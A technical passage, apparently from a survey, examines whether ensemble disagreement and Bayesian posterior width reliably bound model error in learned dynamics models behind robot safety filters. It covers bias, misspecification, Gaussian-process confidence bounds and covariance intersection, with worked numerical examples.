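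The certainty ratio that UPSi uses, aleatoric variance divided by total variance, can even favour the biased model. With 100 data points, straight lines fitted to resampled datasets have predictions at x = 1 with a variance of about 0.0055. Their estimated aleatoric variance is 0.099, so the ratio is 0.099/0.1045, or 0.95. Quadratic curves, which have the right shape, have a prediction variance of about 0.0009 and correctly estimate the noise variance at 0.01, so their ratio is 0.01/0.0109, or 0.92. The straight lines get the higher certainty ratio because their misfit is counted as aleatoric variance.

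An engineer can detect the bias with held-out data by averaging the signed residuals in one region at a time. Ten held-out points between x = 0.9 and x = 1 would have residuals averaging about 0.57, with a standard error of about 0.04. As with the noise test, it is hard to have enough held-out data in every region.

### Bias in models that could express the truth

The straight lines were biased because they had too little capacity. Now suppose the engineer fits c·x², which can match the true curve exactly with c = 1. The prediction can still be biased for several reasons.

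A penalty on large weights can bias the mean prediction. If training minimises the average squared error plus 0.05c², the best value is c = 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05) = 0.8, and the prediction at x = 1 is 0.2 too low. More data does not reduce this error, because the penalty is added to an average and keeps its relative strength. If the engineer instead added a fixed penalty to the *sum* of squared errors, the data would eventually outweigh it. Weight decay in neural networks usually acts like a penalty on the average, so the bias disappears only if the engineer weakens the penalty as the dataset grows.

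Early stopping has a similar effect. With a step size of 0.1, each step of gradient descent closes 4% of the remaining gap between c and 1. Starting from zero, c reaches about 0.87 after 50 steps, leaving a bias of −0.13 at x = 1. Training members from different random starting points produces a spread much smaller than this bias, because training shrinks the differences between members along with the error. If the starting values of c average zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation across members is only about 0.013 after 50 steps.

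Sensor errors cause bias that no training method removes. Suppose the recorded x differs from the true x by a random error with standard deviation 0.2. Readings near 0 then come from true values on both sides of 0, where the outcome x² is positive, so the average outcome is about 0.04 instead of 0. Given only the reading, 0.04 is the right forecast, but the safety proofs define μ as a function of the true state, so a model that predicts 0.04 at x = 0 is biased for their purposes.

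A hidden variable is a more serious problem. Let y = x² + z, where z is +0.5 in half the episodes and −0.5 in the other half, perhaps depending on what a robot is carrying. A model given only x learns the correct average, x², and treats z as noise with variance 0.25. But within any one episode, all its predictions are off by 0.5 in the same direction. If ten such errors add up, the total is 5, while the model's predicted standard deviation is about 1.6. The proofs don't cover this case because their system equation has new noise drawn independently at every step. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, point out that omitting a variable can bias predictions even when it is independent of the remaining variables, as z is here. They argue that this makes the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty less clear. A single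 camera image also hides part of the state, since it shows positions but not speeds, and biased rollouts in image-based models are among the failures reported later.

### What the standard measures leave out

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, argue that the usual measures of epistemic uncertainty omit these biases, which should count because better models or training could reduce them. They divide bias into *approximation error*, the gap between the truth and the best model in the family, and *estimation bias*, the gap between that best model and what training produces on average. Most of the earlier discussion was about approximation error. Jiménez and colleagues think estimation bias matters more for neural networks, which can approximate almost any function but need regularisation to learn from finite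 data.

They also restate a formula for what a network trained on the likelihood loss learns as its variance v, given its mean prediction m:

E[v] = (μ − m)² + σ²

If the model of x² predicts 1/3 at x = 1 and its variance is free to vary with x, the formula gives a variance of 4/9 + 0.01 ≈ 0.45, about 45 times the real noise variance. Training the mean first, or reweighting the loss as Seitzer and colleagues do, may bring m closer to μ, but Jiménez and colleagues note that neither changes the formula.

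Their main experiment uses a one-dimensional function that oscillates quickly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and flattens out on the right, where there is a lot. An ensemble of ten networks smoothed over the oscillations and wrongly estimated high noise and low epistemic uncertainty there. To measure the bias, the researchers repeatedly drew new datasets, retrained the models and compared the average prediction with the true function.

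They tested eight methods and compared each one's bias with its epistemic variance. Variance is in squared units, so this comparison makes the gap look larger than it is. The table below uses the square root of the reported variance instead.

| Method | Epistemic spread, 100 points | Bias, 100 points | Epistemic spread, 500 points | Bias, 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, same data | 0.084 | 0.147 | 0.063 | 0.100 |
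| Ensemble, resampled data | 0.077 | 0.125 | 0.055 | 0.085 |
| Gaussian process | 0.089 | 0.194 | 0.089 | 0.172 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 1.460 | 0.179 | 0.615 | 0.129 |

For both ensembles, the bias is between 1.5 and 1.8 times the spread. That is too large to call negligible, though bias and spread are of the same order and fall at about the same rate with more data. These figures are averages over the whole interval, and the mismatch is worse on the left. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples network weights from a Bayesian posterior, has a spread easily large enough to cover its bias. But its noise estimate was badly wrong, and Jiménez and colleagues attribute the wide spreads of such methods to a failure to learn the function.

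Someone who needs only a total interval for a single prediction might not care how a model divides its uncertainty. The total in the formula above still includes the squared bias, so the interval widens by roughly the right amount. But proofs about rollouts depend on the division, because they treat the aleatoric part as independent noise at each step.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking bias separately on held-out data and treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. They also mention methods that train a second model to predict the first one's errors. These methods can detect bias because they learn from actual errors instead of disagreement, but they require training and maintaining the second model.

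### A Bayesian posterior over wrong models

A posterior protects against bias no better than an ensemble does. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, if the model family contains the true system and standard conditions hold, the posterior becomes approximately Gaussian as data accumulate. Its width then matches how much the best-fitting parameters would vary from one dataset to another, so a 90% posterior interval contains the true parameter about 90% of the time.

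Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart extended the theorem in 2012 to families that do not contain the truth, a situation called *misspecification*. As Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, the posterior then concentrates on the closest wrong model, meaning the one that gives the data the highest expected log-likelihood. Its width is also misleading. Let D be the expected curvature of the negative log-likelihood at the best parameters, for one data point, and V the covariance of its gradient there. With n data points,

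posterior covariance ≈ D⁻¹/n

actual covariance of the estimate ≈ D⁻¹VD⁻¹/n

The second expression is called the *sandwich covariance*. In a correct model V equals D, and the two expressions agree.

For straight lines fitted to 1,000 points from x², the posterior standard deviation of the line's height at x = 1 is about 0.020. The actual variation between datasets is about 0.023, so the posterior is somewhat too narrow. Correcting its width with the sandwich covariance would barely improve safety, because that covariance describes only how much the fitted line varies around the best straight line, which is itself 0.667 away from the true value at x = 1.

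The Bernstein-von Mises theorem requires conditions that neural networks do not obviously meet. One condition that Bochkina (2022) lists in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* is a single best parameter vector. Swapping two hidden units in a network changes the weights without changing any prediction, so different weights can fit equally well. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) removes the usual smoothness conditions for models whose log-likelihood is concave in the parameters, but a neural network's log-likelihood generally isn't.

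### When the noise varies but the model keeps it constant

Even when the family contains the true mean, the posterior may take an extremely long time to settle on it. Grünwald and van Ommen showed this in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014; shorter version in *Bayesian Analysis*, 2017). They used ordinary linear regression with constant noise and up to 50 input variables, and used Bayes' theorem to weight models with different numbers of inputs. The true mean was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, so the candidates included the best model, which had four inputs.

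The model was wrong only about the noise. A simulated coin toss made each data point either "easy", with all inputs and the output exactly zero, or normal, with a noise variance of 1/20. The easy points lie exactly on the correct regression function. In a control experiment, every point had a noise variance of 1/40, the average of the two kinds.

Standard Bayesian inference worked very well in the control experiment. With the easy points, however, averaged over 30 runs, the posterior favoured models with far too many inputs, predicted badly and was overconfident about its accuracy. It recovered only at very large sample sizes, and needed even more data when the models could use up to 100 inputs instead of 50. The researchers suspect that it would never recover with an unlimited number of inputs, but the experiments do not prove this.

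A mixture of models can fit the data better than any single model in the family. At the easy points, the candidate models all predict nearly zero. Elsewhere, models with many inputs make different predictions, which spreads out the combined prediction. The mixture therefore has low variance at the easy points and higher variance elsewhere, as the data do, although each model in it assumes constant noise. Bayesian inference favors the mixture because its likelihood is high, even though its average prediction is worse.

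Grünwald and van Ommen call their example "evilly chosen" and say further study is needed to determine whether real data behave this way. Dynamics data could resemble it, because a robot that stands still half the time records many nearly noiseless transitions. A network that predicts its own variance avoids this mistake, but a Gaussian process with constant noise does not.

Their repair raises the likelihood to a power η, called the *learning rate*, before combining it with the prior:

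posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η = 1 this is standard Bayes, and with η = 0 the data have no influence. Grünwald and van Ommen's algorithm, SafeBayes, tries 25 values of η between 1 and 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order, computes the posterior from the points so far, and records the expected log-loss on the next point when a single model drawn at random from that posterior makes the prediction. It then picks the η with the lowest total loss. Scoring single models is essential because a mixture can score well even when each model in it scores badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen scored the mixture instead, the method chose η close to 1 and did not fix the problem.

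SafeBayes was almost as good as standard Bayes when the model was correct and far better when it was not. With the easy points, it needed about twice as much data to reach a given accuracy, which is the best one could expect when half the points carry little information. Its theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results because it requires a bound on how much the models' likelihoods can differ and uses an average of all the posteriors computed along the way. Computing 25 posteriors for every data point would also take a great deal of computation for a neural network.

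Changing the learning rate η cannot make up for a model's lack of capacity, and straight lines fitted to x² converge to 1/3 for every η above zero. The learning rate cannot fully correct the posterior's width either because, as Jewson notes, one number cannot generally match the sandwich covariance for all parameters. In the example, matching it requires η = 1 for the line's height at x = 0 and about 0.66 for its slope. *Variational bagging* (2025) instead combines posteriors fitted to resampled datasets. The differences between these posteriors reflect how much the estimate really varies, but the posteriors still centre on the closest wrong model.

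### Does enough capacity make the bias negligible?

The capacity argument that Frauenknecht and colleagues give for the mean assumption holds for approximation error. It also holds for the whole bias if the model has a fixed number of parameters, includes the truth, and is given the full state without error. A quadratic curve fitted to the x² data by least squares is unbiased with as few as three distinct points, and with 1,000 points its standard deviation at x = 1 is about 0.0095. Any one dataset will still give a slightly wrong curve, and averaging members trained on that dataset will not remove the error. But members trained on resampled data disagree by about the same amount, so here their disagreement indicates the typical size of the error.

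A neural network is useful because it doesn't require knowing the formula in advance, but that flexibility reintroduces bias. *On lower bounds for the bias-variance trade-off* (Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber, 2020) explains the difference by the amount of data per parameter, which is n/p for n data points and p parameters. In a flexible model p may exceed n, so an estimate at one state has to use data from neighbouring states, where the true mean is different.

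The simplest way of borrowing is to estimate the curve at x = 0 by averaging all measurements within a distance h. The bias is the average of x² over that window, which is h²/3. With n points spread over [−1, 1], the window contains about nh of them, so the variance is 0.01/(nh). Widening the window therefore increases the bias and reduces the variance. With 1,000 points, the total squared error is lowest at h ≈ 0.12, where the bias is 0.0046 and the standard deviation 0.0092. More data shrinks both, but at the best window the bias is always half the standard deviation. An engineer who tunes a model for accuracy therefore ends up with a bias that is small but not negligible compared with the remaining uncertainty.

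Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber prove that no method can avoid this trade-off in several standard problems. If an estimator's bias at a point shrinks faster than the best achievable error rate, its variance blows up. Their result covers every estimator, including networks with more parameters than data points, which some researchers had hoped were exempt. *Lower bounds for the trade-off between bias and mean absolute deviation* (2023) adds that the trade-off holds both at single points and on average over the function, but not always when estimating a long list of numbers that are mostly zero. The theorems concern idealised settings and worst cases over classes of functions, so a particular robot may be an easier case, but someone would have to show that.

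Narrowing the window to about 0.062 reduces the bias to a tenth of the standard deviation but raises the standard deviation by 38%, to 0.0127. Statisticians often accept more variance for less bias when they need valid confidence intervals. The same trade would suit a safety proof, because disagreement can reveal variance but not shared bias. Training a network to the lowest held-out error does not make this trade.

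The bias is probably small in the middle of the data when the system is smooth and has few dimensions, its state is fully measured, and data is plentiful, as with the simulated cart and pole. Even then, a flexible model cannot make the bias exactly zero at every point of the certain set, so a proof would need to allow for a nonzero bias and bound it.

At the edge of the data, x = 1, the same averaging method has neighbours on only one side, all of them lower. With h at 0.12, the bias is about −0.11, roughly 24 times its size in the middle, while the standard deviation is only about 0.015. Better methods reduce this bias by fitting local slopes, but they must also estimate those slopes from data on one side.

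## When ensemble disagreement or posterior width tracks model error

Disagreement between ensemble members can measure only the part of the error that they don't all share. It tracks the error's size on average if the truth is statistically like one more member. Suppose the predictions of five members and the true mean at some input are six independent draws from a distribution with variance v. The expected squared distance between the truth and the members' average is then v + v/5 = 1.2v, and the members' expected variance around their own average is 0.8v. The expected variance among members is two-thirds of the expected squared error whatever v is, so an engineer could estimate the typical error from the disagreement.

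With only five members, that estimate is noisy. If the draws are Gaussian, the members' variance at a given input has a 36% chance of being below v/2 and a 2.6% chance of being below v/10. A search for plans with little disagreement will favour inputs where the variance is low by chance.

### Exact cases

Bayesian inference with the right prior makes the truth behave like one more draw from the posterior. Suppose that θ, an unknown coefficient in a robot's dynamics, comes from a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and that each measurement of θ has independent noise with variance 1. After n measurements with average ȳ, the posterior is Gaussian with

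mean = nȳ/(n + 1), variance = 1/(n + 1)

With four measurements, the posterior variance is 0.2. Across many robots whose coefficients come from this prior, the squared error of the posterior mean also averages 0.2, and the 90% interval contains θ 90% of the time. Bayesian linear regression is the same calculation with several coefficients, and it is exact if the prior and the noise level are right.

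This is an average over the robots the prior describes, but a safety proof is about one robot. If θ is 3 for that robot, the prior pulls the posterior mean 0.6 too low on average, and the 90% interval contains θ only about 63% of the time. If θ is 0, the interval contains it about 93% of the time.

Gaussian processes extend the calculation to whole functions. Their prior is a *kernel* k(x,x′), the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−s²/2l²), where s is the distance between the inputs and l is the *length-scale*, which determines how quickly the function can change. The posterior variance at x is

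k(x,x) − kₙ(x)ᵀ(Kₙ + λI)⁻¹kₙ(x)

Here Kₙ contains the covariances among the n measured inputs, kₙ(x) contains their covariances with x, and λ is the noise variance. The posterior width depends on which inputs the agent has measured but not on the outcomes, so surprising outcomes cannot widen it unless the engineer refits the kernel.

The width is therefore only as accurate as the kernel. Suppose the agent has measured the function once, at 0, with noise variance 0.01. At a distance of 0.2, a model with length-scale 0.5 has a posterior standard deviation of 0.40, which is exactly right for functions with that length-scale. If their length-scale is actually 0.2, the model's standard deviation is still 0.40, but the prediction's typical error is 0.86.

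### What the consistency theorems guarantee

Two classical theorems describe what happens to a posterior as data accumulate. Joseph Doob proved the first in 1949. If the true parameter is drawn from the prior, and unlimited data would identify it, then the posterior concentrates on it with probability one.

Doob's theorem holds with probability one under the prior, so it allows exceptions as long as the prior gives them a total probability of zero, and a real system may be one of them. A prior over straight lines gives the curve x² probability zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing about that curve. A Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel gives total probability zero to functions with a jump, such as one that describes a foot striking the floor. With infinitely many unknowns, even a very broad prior can fail. In the 1960s David Freedman constructed examples in which the posterior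 converges to the wrong answer even though the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth.

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem is stronger because it applies to one fixed truth and also describes the posterior's width. In the example with θ = 3, increasing the number of measurements from 4 to 400 raises the coverage of the 90% interval from 63% to almost 90%, because the data outweigh the prior. The theorem requires two conditions from the previous section, that the model family contains the truth and that only one set of parameters fits best (*identifiability*). *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) also lists a smooth likelihood and a prior that does not rule out the truth.

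The standard version also requires the number of parameters to stay fixed as data accumulate, which isn't true of Gaussian processes. Both theorems describe the limit of unlimited data and give no sample size at which an engineer can start to rely on them.

### The calibrated-model assumption

Proofs in learning-based control need a statement about finite data, and many of them simply assume one. A recent example is Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, who study agents that must stay safe while an adversary, such as an uncooperative driver, also acts on the system. Without the adversary, their assumption is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

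|μ(s,a) − mₙ(s,a)| ≤ βₙuₙ(s,a), for all s, a and n

Here μ is the true mean, mₙ is the model's mean after n rounds of learning, uₙ is its epistemic standard deviation, and βₙ is a scaling factor that may grow with n. The inequality applies to each state variable separately.

This literature calls such a model "calibrated", but the requirement differs from ordinary calibration. A model whose 90% intervals contain the true mean at 90% of inputs is calibrated in the usual sense, but it violates this assumption at the other 10%. A model whose intervals are ten times too wide satisfies the assumption. The assumption is weaker than UPSi's mean assumption in one useful way, because it allows the mean to be biased as long as the bias stays within βₙuₙ.

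Ganguly and colleagues call the assumption crucial because without it, acting on epistemic uncertainty does not provably guide exploration. They write that it holds for functions of bounded norm in a known class, and that engineers can recalibrate the one-step predictions of neural networks. Recalibration usually means adjusting the intervals until they contain held-out outcomes at the stated rate, which ensures that rate only on average over similar inputs. A recalibrated network may still be badly wrong at 1% of inputs, which violates the assumption.

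### A formula for βₙ

For Gaussian processes, mathematicians can derive the assumption from simpler ones. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved that the inequality holds for all inputs and all n, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

βₙ = B + R√(2(γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

where n now counts measurements and

- B is an upper bound on the *norm* of the true function, a measure of how large and how changeable it is relative to the kernel.
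- R limits the noise. For Gaussian noise, it is the standard deviation, or any larger number.
- γₙ is the *maximum information gain*, the most that n measurements could reduce the uncertainty about the function. For the squared exponential kernel with d inputs, it grows no faster than about (ln n)^(d+1).
- δ is the allowed probability that the inequality fails anywhere, at any time.

The minimum norm a function can have is larger when it makes the same change over a shorter distance. For example, with a squared exponential kernel of length-scale 0.5, a function that falls from 1 to −1 over a distance of 1 must have a norm of at least 1.5. If it falls the same amount over a distance of 0.2, its norm must be at least 5.1.

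The first term in βₙ, B, accounts for the pull of the prior, which made the estimate 0.6 too low in the example with θ = 3. The second term accounts for measurement noise. With B = 2, R = 0.5, γₙ = 10 and δ = 0.01, βₙ is about 4.8. An ordinary 99% Bayesian interval extends 2.6 standard deviations from the mean, but it covers only one input at one time.

The engineer must know B, the bound on the function's norm, before learning starts. Chowdhury and Gopalan's algorithms take it as an input, along with the kernel and R, a conservative bound on the process noise. Data can give a lower bound on the norm, as in the example of the falling function, but never an upper bound, because a narrow spike between two measurements could make the norm arbitrarily large without affecting either of them. If the true norm is 4 instead of 2, the formula gives 6.8 instead of 4.8. The theorem doesn't provide a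 way to obtain R either.

### How engineers use the formula

*Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) points out that control papers commonly set βₙ to a convenient constant instead of computing it, because the theoretical value is often too large to be useful and the information gain γₙ is hard to evaluate. The resulting controllers may work, but they lose the guarantees that motivated the use of Gaussian processes. A constant also ignores the growth of γₙ with more data, and it is unclear how to derive one from the properties of a real system.

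Fiedler and colleagues replaced the worst-case information gain with a quantity computed from the inputs actually on record:

βₙ = B + R√(ln det(Kₙ + λ̄I) − 2 ln δ)

where λ̄ is the larger of 1 and the model's noise variance. They tested this on 50 random functions. For each function, they drew 10,000 datasets of 50 points with noise of standard deviation 0.5, and checked whether the interval contained the function at 1,000 grid points. With the correct squared exponential kernel, βₙ was between 4.2 and 4.9, depending on δ, and the intervals contained the whole function every time.

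The test went differently when the functions had a length-scale of 0.2 and the model used 0.5. The bound then failed more often than δ allows for some of the functions:

| Allowed failure rate δ | Functions that exceeded it (of 50) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 12 |
| 0.0001 | 13 |

These violations did not appear in test functions generated the usual way, by summing kernel functions at random centres. A safety claim tested only on such functions may therefore look more robust than it is.

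Using a length-scale that is too short is safer than using one that is too long. Fiedler and colleagues state that the guarantee holds unchanged in this case, and they found no violations when they swapped the two length-scales. However, B must bound the norm under the shorter length-scale, and that norm can be up to 1.6 times as large for the same function. They also derived a bound that allows for a wrong kernel. It contained every function, but its average width was about 95, even though a function with a norm of 2 stays between −2 and 2.

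Engineers usually choose the length-scale by maximising the likelihood of the data. The theorem doesn't cover this, because it requires a kernel fixed in advance. Fiedler and colleagues say that how to include this step is an important open question.

### Where disagreement between networks comes from

Ensembles of neural networks have no comparable formula for βₙ. Their members differ because of random starting weights, resampled data or deliberately added randomness, and each source captures a different part of the uncertainty.

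Suppose every ensemble member predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, but x₂ is zero throughout the training data. Gradient descent never changes w₂, so each member keeps its random starting value. At the input (0, 1), the variance of the members' predictions is the variance of those starting values, whether the true w₂ is 0.1 or 10. Random starting weights therefore make members disagree where data is missing, but the initialisation scheme determines how much. The members agree on w₁ because they all converge to the same least-squares value, even if noise has made it inaccurate.

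Resampling the data instead makes the members' estimates of w₁ differ slightly, which reflects the noise, but adds no disagreement about w₂. The probabilistic ensembles of Chua and colleagues use both sources of disagreement.

*Randomised priors*, which Osband and colleagues introduced to deep reinforcement learning in 2018, combine the two effects in the right proportions. Take the coefficient θ again, with its prior variance and noise variance of 1. Each ensemble member draws its own value θ₀ from the prior, adds fresh noise eᵢ to every measurement yᵢ, and minimises

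Σ(yᵢ + eᵢ − θ)² + (θ − θ₀)²

The solution is θ = (nȳ + Σeᵢ + θ₀)/(n + 1). The added noise has a total variance of n and θ₀ has a variance of 1, so the variance across members is (n + 1)/(n + 1)² = 1/(n + 1), which equals the posterior variance. With four measurements, this variance is 0.20, of which the added noise contributes 0.16 and the random θ₀ contributes 0.04.

In another version, each member combines a fixed random function, such as an untrained network, with a second network trained to correct it. The second network learns to cancel the random function on the training data, but elsewhere the random function still affects the prediction. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) explains that randomised priors give exact posterior samples only under certain conditions, including that the model is linear in its parameters, which neural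 networks generally are not.

### Very wide networks

Extremely wide networks are an exception. If the weights are suitably scaled, then as width goes to infinity, training changes each weight so little that the network's output is effectively linear in the weights. He and colleagues use this to calculate what an ensemble converges to.

The spread of a standard ensemble depends on two kernels. One describes the random functions that the networks compute before training. The other, the *neural tangent kernel*, determines how a correction at one input changes the prediction at another. A Bayesian posterior would use the same kernel for both. In ordinary training the two kernels differ, so the ensemble's spread is not the posterior width for any prior defined by a kernel.

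The difference can be large. Suppose the starting functions have a variance of 1 at each of two inputs and a correlation of 0.6, and the tangent kernel has a variance of 2 and a correlation of 0.5. After training on a noiseless measurement at the first input, the members' variance at the second input is 1 + 0.25 − 0.6 = 0.65. A posterior with the tangent kernel as its prior would have a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.25) = 1.5 there.

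He and colleagues correct this by adding a fixed random function to each member, which supplies the missing variance. They prove that, at infinite width, each trained member is an exact posterior sample and the spread is never smaller than a standard ensemble's. In a test with networks 512 units wide, trained on 20 points from a one-dimensional curve, the corrected ensemble closely matched the posterior they calculated. The correction adds very little computation, but on handwritten digits it increased the error rate of ten-member ensembles by about 0.2 percentage points.

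Even an exact posterior is only as good as its prior, and here the prior comes from the network's architecture rather than from knowledge about the robot. He et al. write that they cannot say in general when the wider spread will help, because in practice the model is always misspecified. The theory also does not cover ordinary networks, whose weights change substantially during training.

### Random seeds and limited data

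In October 2025, Jain and Bates offered an explanation of ensembles that does not treat them as approximate posteriors. They study classification and measure epistemic uncertainty by *mutual information*, the expected reduction in the entropy of a prediction from learning the model's true parameters. With two classes and plenty of data, it is approximately

(variance of the predicted probability)/(2p(1 − p))

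where p is the true probability of one class. The variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the mutual information does too. The same variance counts for about 25 times as much at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5, because an uncertain prediction has more room to improve where the outcome is nearly certain.

They then prove that training models on resampled data gives an asymptotically correct estimate of this quantity, under conditions slightly stronger than those of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. For neural networks, they split the estimate into a part due to resampling and a part due to the random seed, which controls the starting weights and the order of the data. The members of a standard deep ensemble all train on the same data, so only the seed varies.

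Jain and Bates measured the parts on four tasks, with ensembles of four networks for ImageNet and ten for the other tasks. The first two columns of results show each part's typical size relative to the seed part. The last column shows how well a standard ensemble and the seed part agree on which inputs are most uncertain.

| Task | Training examples | Resampling part | Standard ensemble | Rank correlation |
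|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50,000 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1.28 million | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News topics | 120,000 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The seed part is always larger, and a standard ensemble captures most of it. By these figures, the ensemble's estimate is roughly 55% to 80% of the total. Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles work because they capture most of an asymptotically correct estimate.

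But the theorem does not support the part of the uncertainty that the ensembles capture. It assumes that each dataset has a single best set of parameters and that training finds it, so the seed should make no difference. In the experiments, the seed accounts for most of the variation between networks, so the theorem does not apply to them. Jain and Bates acknowledge that correct specification and identifiability can seem tenuous for deep networks. Their experiments also compare measures of uncertainty only with one another, not with the models' errors, so they cannot show whether any of the measures is large enough.

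### Larger networks disagree less

Disagreement can shrink without a matching fall in error, for example when each member of an ensemble is itself an ensemble. Suppose each network's error is a shared 0.1 plus an independent part with standard deviation 0.2. Single networks have a spread of 0.2 and a typical error of 0.22. If each member is the average of 64 networks, the spread falls to 0.025, but the typical error is still 0.10 because averaging does not reduce the shared part.

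In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) trained networks on four noisy points from a sine curve. As the number of networks averaged in each ensemble member rose from 1 to 64, the disagreement between members fell steadily, including in the gaps between the points.

Kirsch found a similar effect in ordinary ensembles. Ten-network ensembles trained on handwritten digits disagreed less as the networks grew wider, while their accuracy stayed about the same. The effect was strongest on ordinary test digits. Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network is an implicit ensemble, whose layers average over many internal units. Kirsch also extracted ten different sub-networks from a single wide network and found that they disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks. Kirsch notes that this result is consistent with the hypothesis but does not prove it.

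Kirsch also suggests a link to the theory of infinitely wide networks, arguing that they all converge to the same function whatever their starting weights. The calculation by He and colleagues contradicts this. The tangent kernel becomes the same for every network, but the starting functions remain random, leaving a variance of 0.65 in the example above. If wide networks do lose their disagreement, this theory alone does not explain why.

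Wider networks may disagree less because they really depend less on their starting weights, so lower disagreement is not a failure in itself. It causes a problem when a method compares disagreement with a fixed threshold, as a safety filter does to determine its certain set. Switching to wider networks could enlarge that set without making the predictions in it more accurate. Kirsch's network experiments were mostly on image classification, so the size of the effect in dynamics models is uncertain.

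### Training one network to report its own uncertainty

Training several networks takes more computation than training one, so some researchers have tried to make a single network output its epistemic variance u along with its mean m and noise variance v. The difficulty is finding a loss that teaches it the right u. One option is to score the combined prediction:

(m − s′)²/(u + v) + log(u + v)

This depends only on the sum of u and v, so a noise variance of 0.30 with an epistemic variance of 0.027 scores the same as the reverse. Another option is to draw possible means from a Gaussian with variance u and average their losses:

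((m − s′)² + u)/v + log v

This is always lowest at u = 0, however little data there is. A penalty can keep u above zero, but then the strength of the penalty determines the value of u.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman concluded more generally in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) that the losses proposed for such networks do not reward faithful representation of epistemic uncertainty. A recorded transition shows how far the outcome was from the prediction, but not how much the prediction would have changed with different data. Ensembles avoid this problem because they retrain the model.

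### Ranking errors and improving control

Ensembles have worked well in practice despite these gaps in the theory. They need no special training method, and engineers can train their members in parallel. He et al. note that ensembles have outperformed existing Bayesian neural networks in tests of uncertainty estimates, although those networks have a better theoretical justification.

For many purposes, disagreement only needs to rank predictions by how likely they are to be wrong. Kirsch split pretrained image classifiers into sub-models and sorted test images by how much the sub-models disagreed. For one family of networks, the largest sets of sub-models were better than the original network's uncertainty at identifying the images it would get wrong, but their calibration error was worse throughout.

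Ensembles also help with control. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever et al., 2021) trained models on 500 recorded episodes from each of several simulated systems and used them to plan. When the networks predicted only a mean, an ensemble doubled the reward on a task of catching a ball in a cup and raised it by up to 20% on the others. When the networks also predicted a variance, ensembles did significantly better than single networks on every system except the cart and pole. Computation grew in proportion to the number of ensemble members.

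These gains do not show that disagreement matched the error, because the planner averaged the predicted reward over the members. Averaging makes any one member's mistakes harder to exploit, even if disagreement is never measured. The planner could still exploit mistakes that the members shared. On a simulated humanoid, where every type of model failed, it found actions that made the body float in mid-air. Lutter and colleagues also found that lower prediction error did not reliably lead to better plans.

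Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, use disagreement directly. Their agent plans with the model's mean prediction and maximises

reward + λₙ × epistemic uncertainty

added up over the episode, so it is drawn to places that it knows little about. A radio-controlled car learned a difficult parking manoeuvre this way in 20 real-world trials and outperformed the previous best method. Sukhija and colleagues also prove that the average gap between their agent's return and the best possible return shrinks towards zero for many common kernels. The proof covers Gaussian processes with a known bound on the norm and known process noise. For neural networks, the guarantee needs the calibrated-model assumption.

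Exploration can tolerate errors that a safety filter cannot. If disagreement is a third of the true error everywhere, tripling λₙ restores the intended behaviour. If disagreement is accurate in 99% of the region but close to zero in the rest, the exploring agent gets almost no bonus for visiting that 1% and may learn more slowly. A safety filter that relies on the same estimate would include the 1% in its certain set and could approve plans that pass through it.

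## How the assumptions combine into a safety guarantee

UPSi's safety proof relies on a region that must contain every state the system can reach. The filter builds this region by merging the predictions of several networks into one and tracking the possible deviations from it over several steps. It approves an action only if the whole region stays within limits.

### Covariance intersection

Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity. One reads 1.0 with an error variance of at most 0.5, and the other reads 1.4 with an error variance of at most 1.0. Covariance intersection combines two readings x₁ and x₂, with variances P₁ and P₂, as follows:

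1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x = P(ωx₁/P₁ + (1 − ω)x₂/P₂)

Here ω is a weight between 0 and 1. Equal weights (ω = 1/2) give x = 1.133 and P = 0.667. The Kalman update gives the same x, but its variance is 0.333 because it assumes independent errors. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the actual error variance can reach 0.648, which is almost twice the Kalman variance but still below 0.667.

The proof uses the fact that the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. If the readings have errors e₁ and e₂, the combined error is P(ωe₁/P₁ + (1 − ω)e₂/P₂), and its expected square is at most

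P²(ωE[e₁²]/P₁² + (1 − ω)E[e₂²]/P₂²)

Since E[e₁²] ≤ P₁ and E[e₂²] ≤ P₂, this is at most P²(ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂), which equals P. The calculation doesn't use the correlation between the errors. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) proves the corresponding result for any number of estimates with several variables each.

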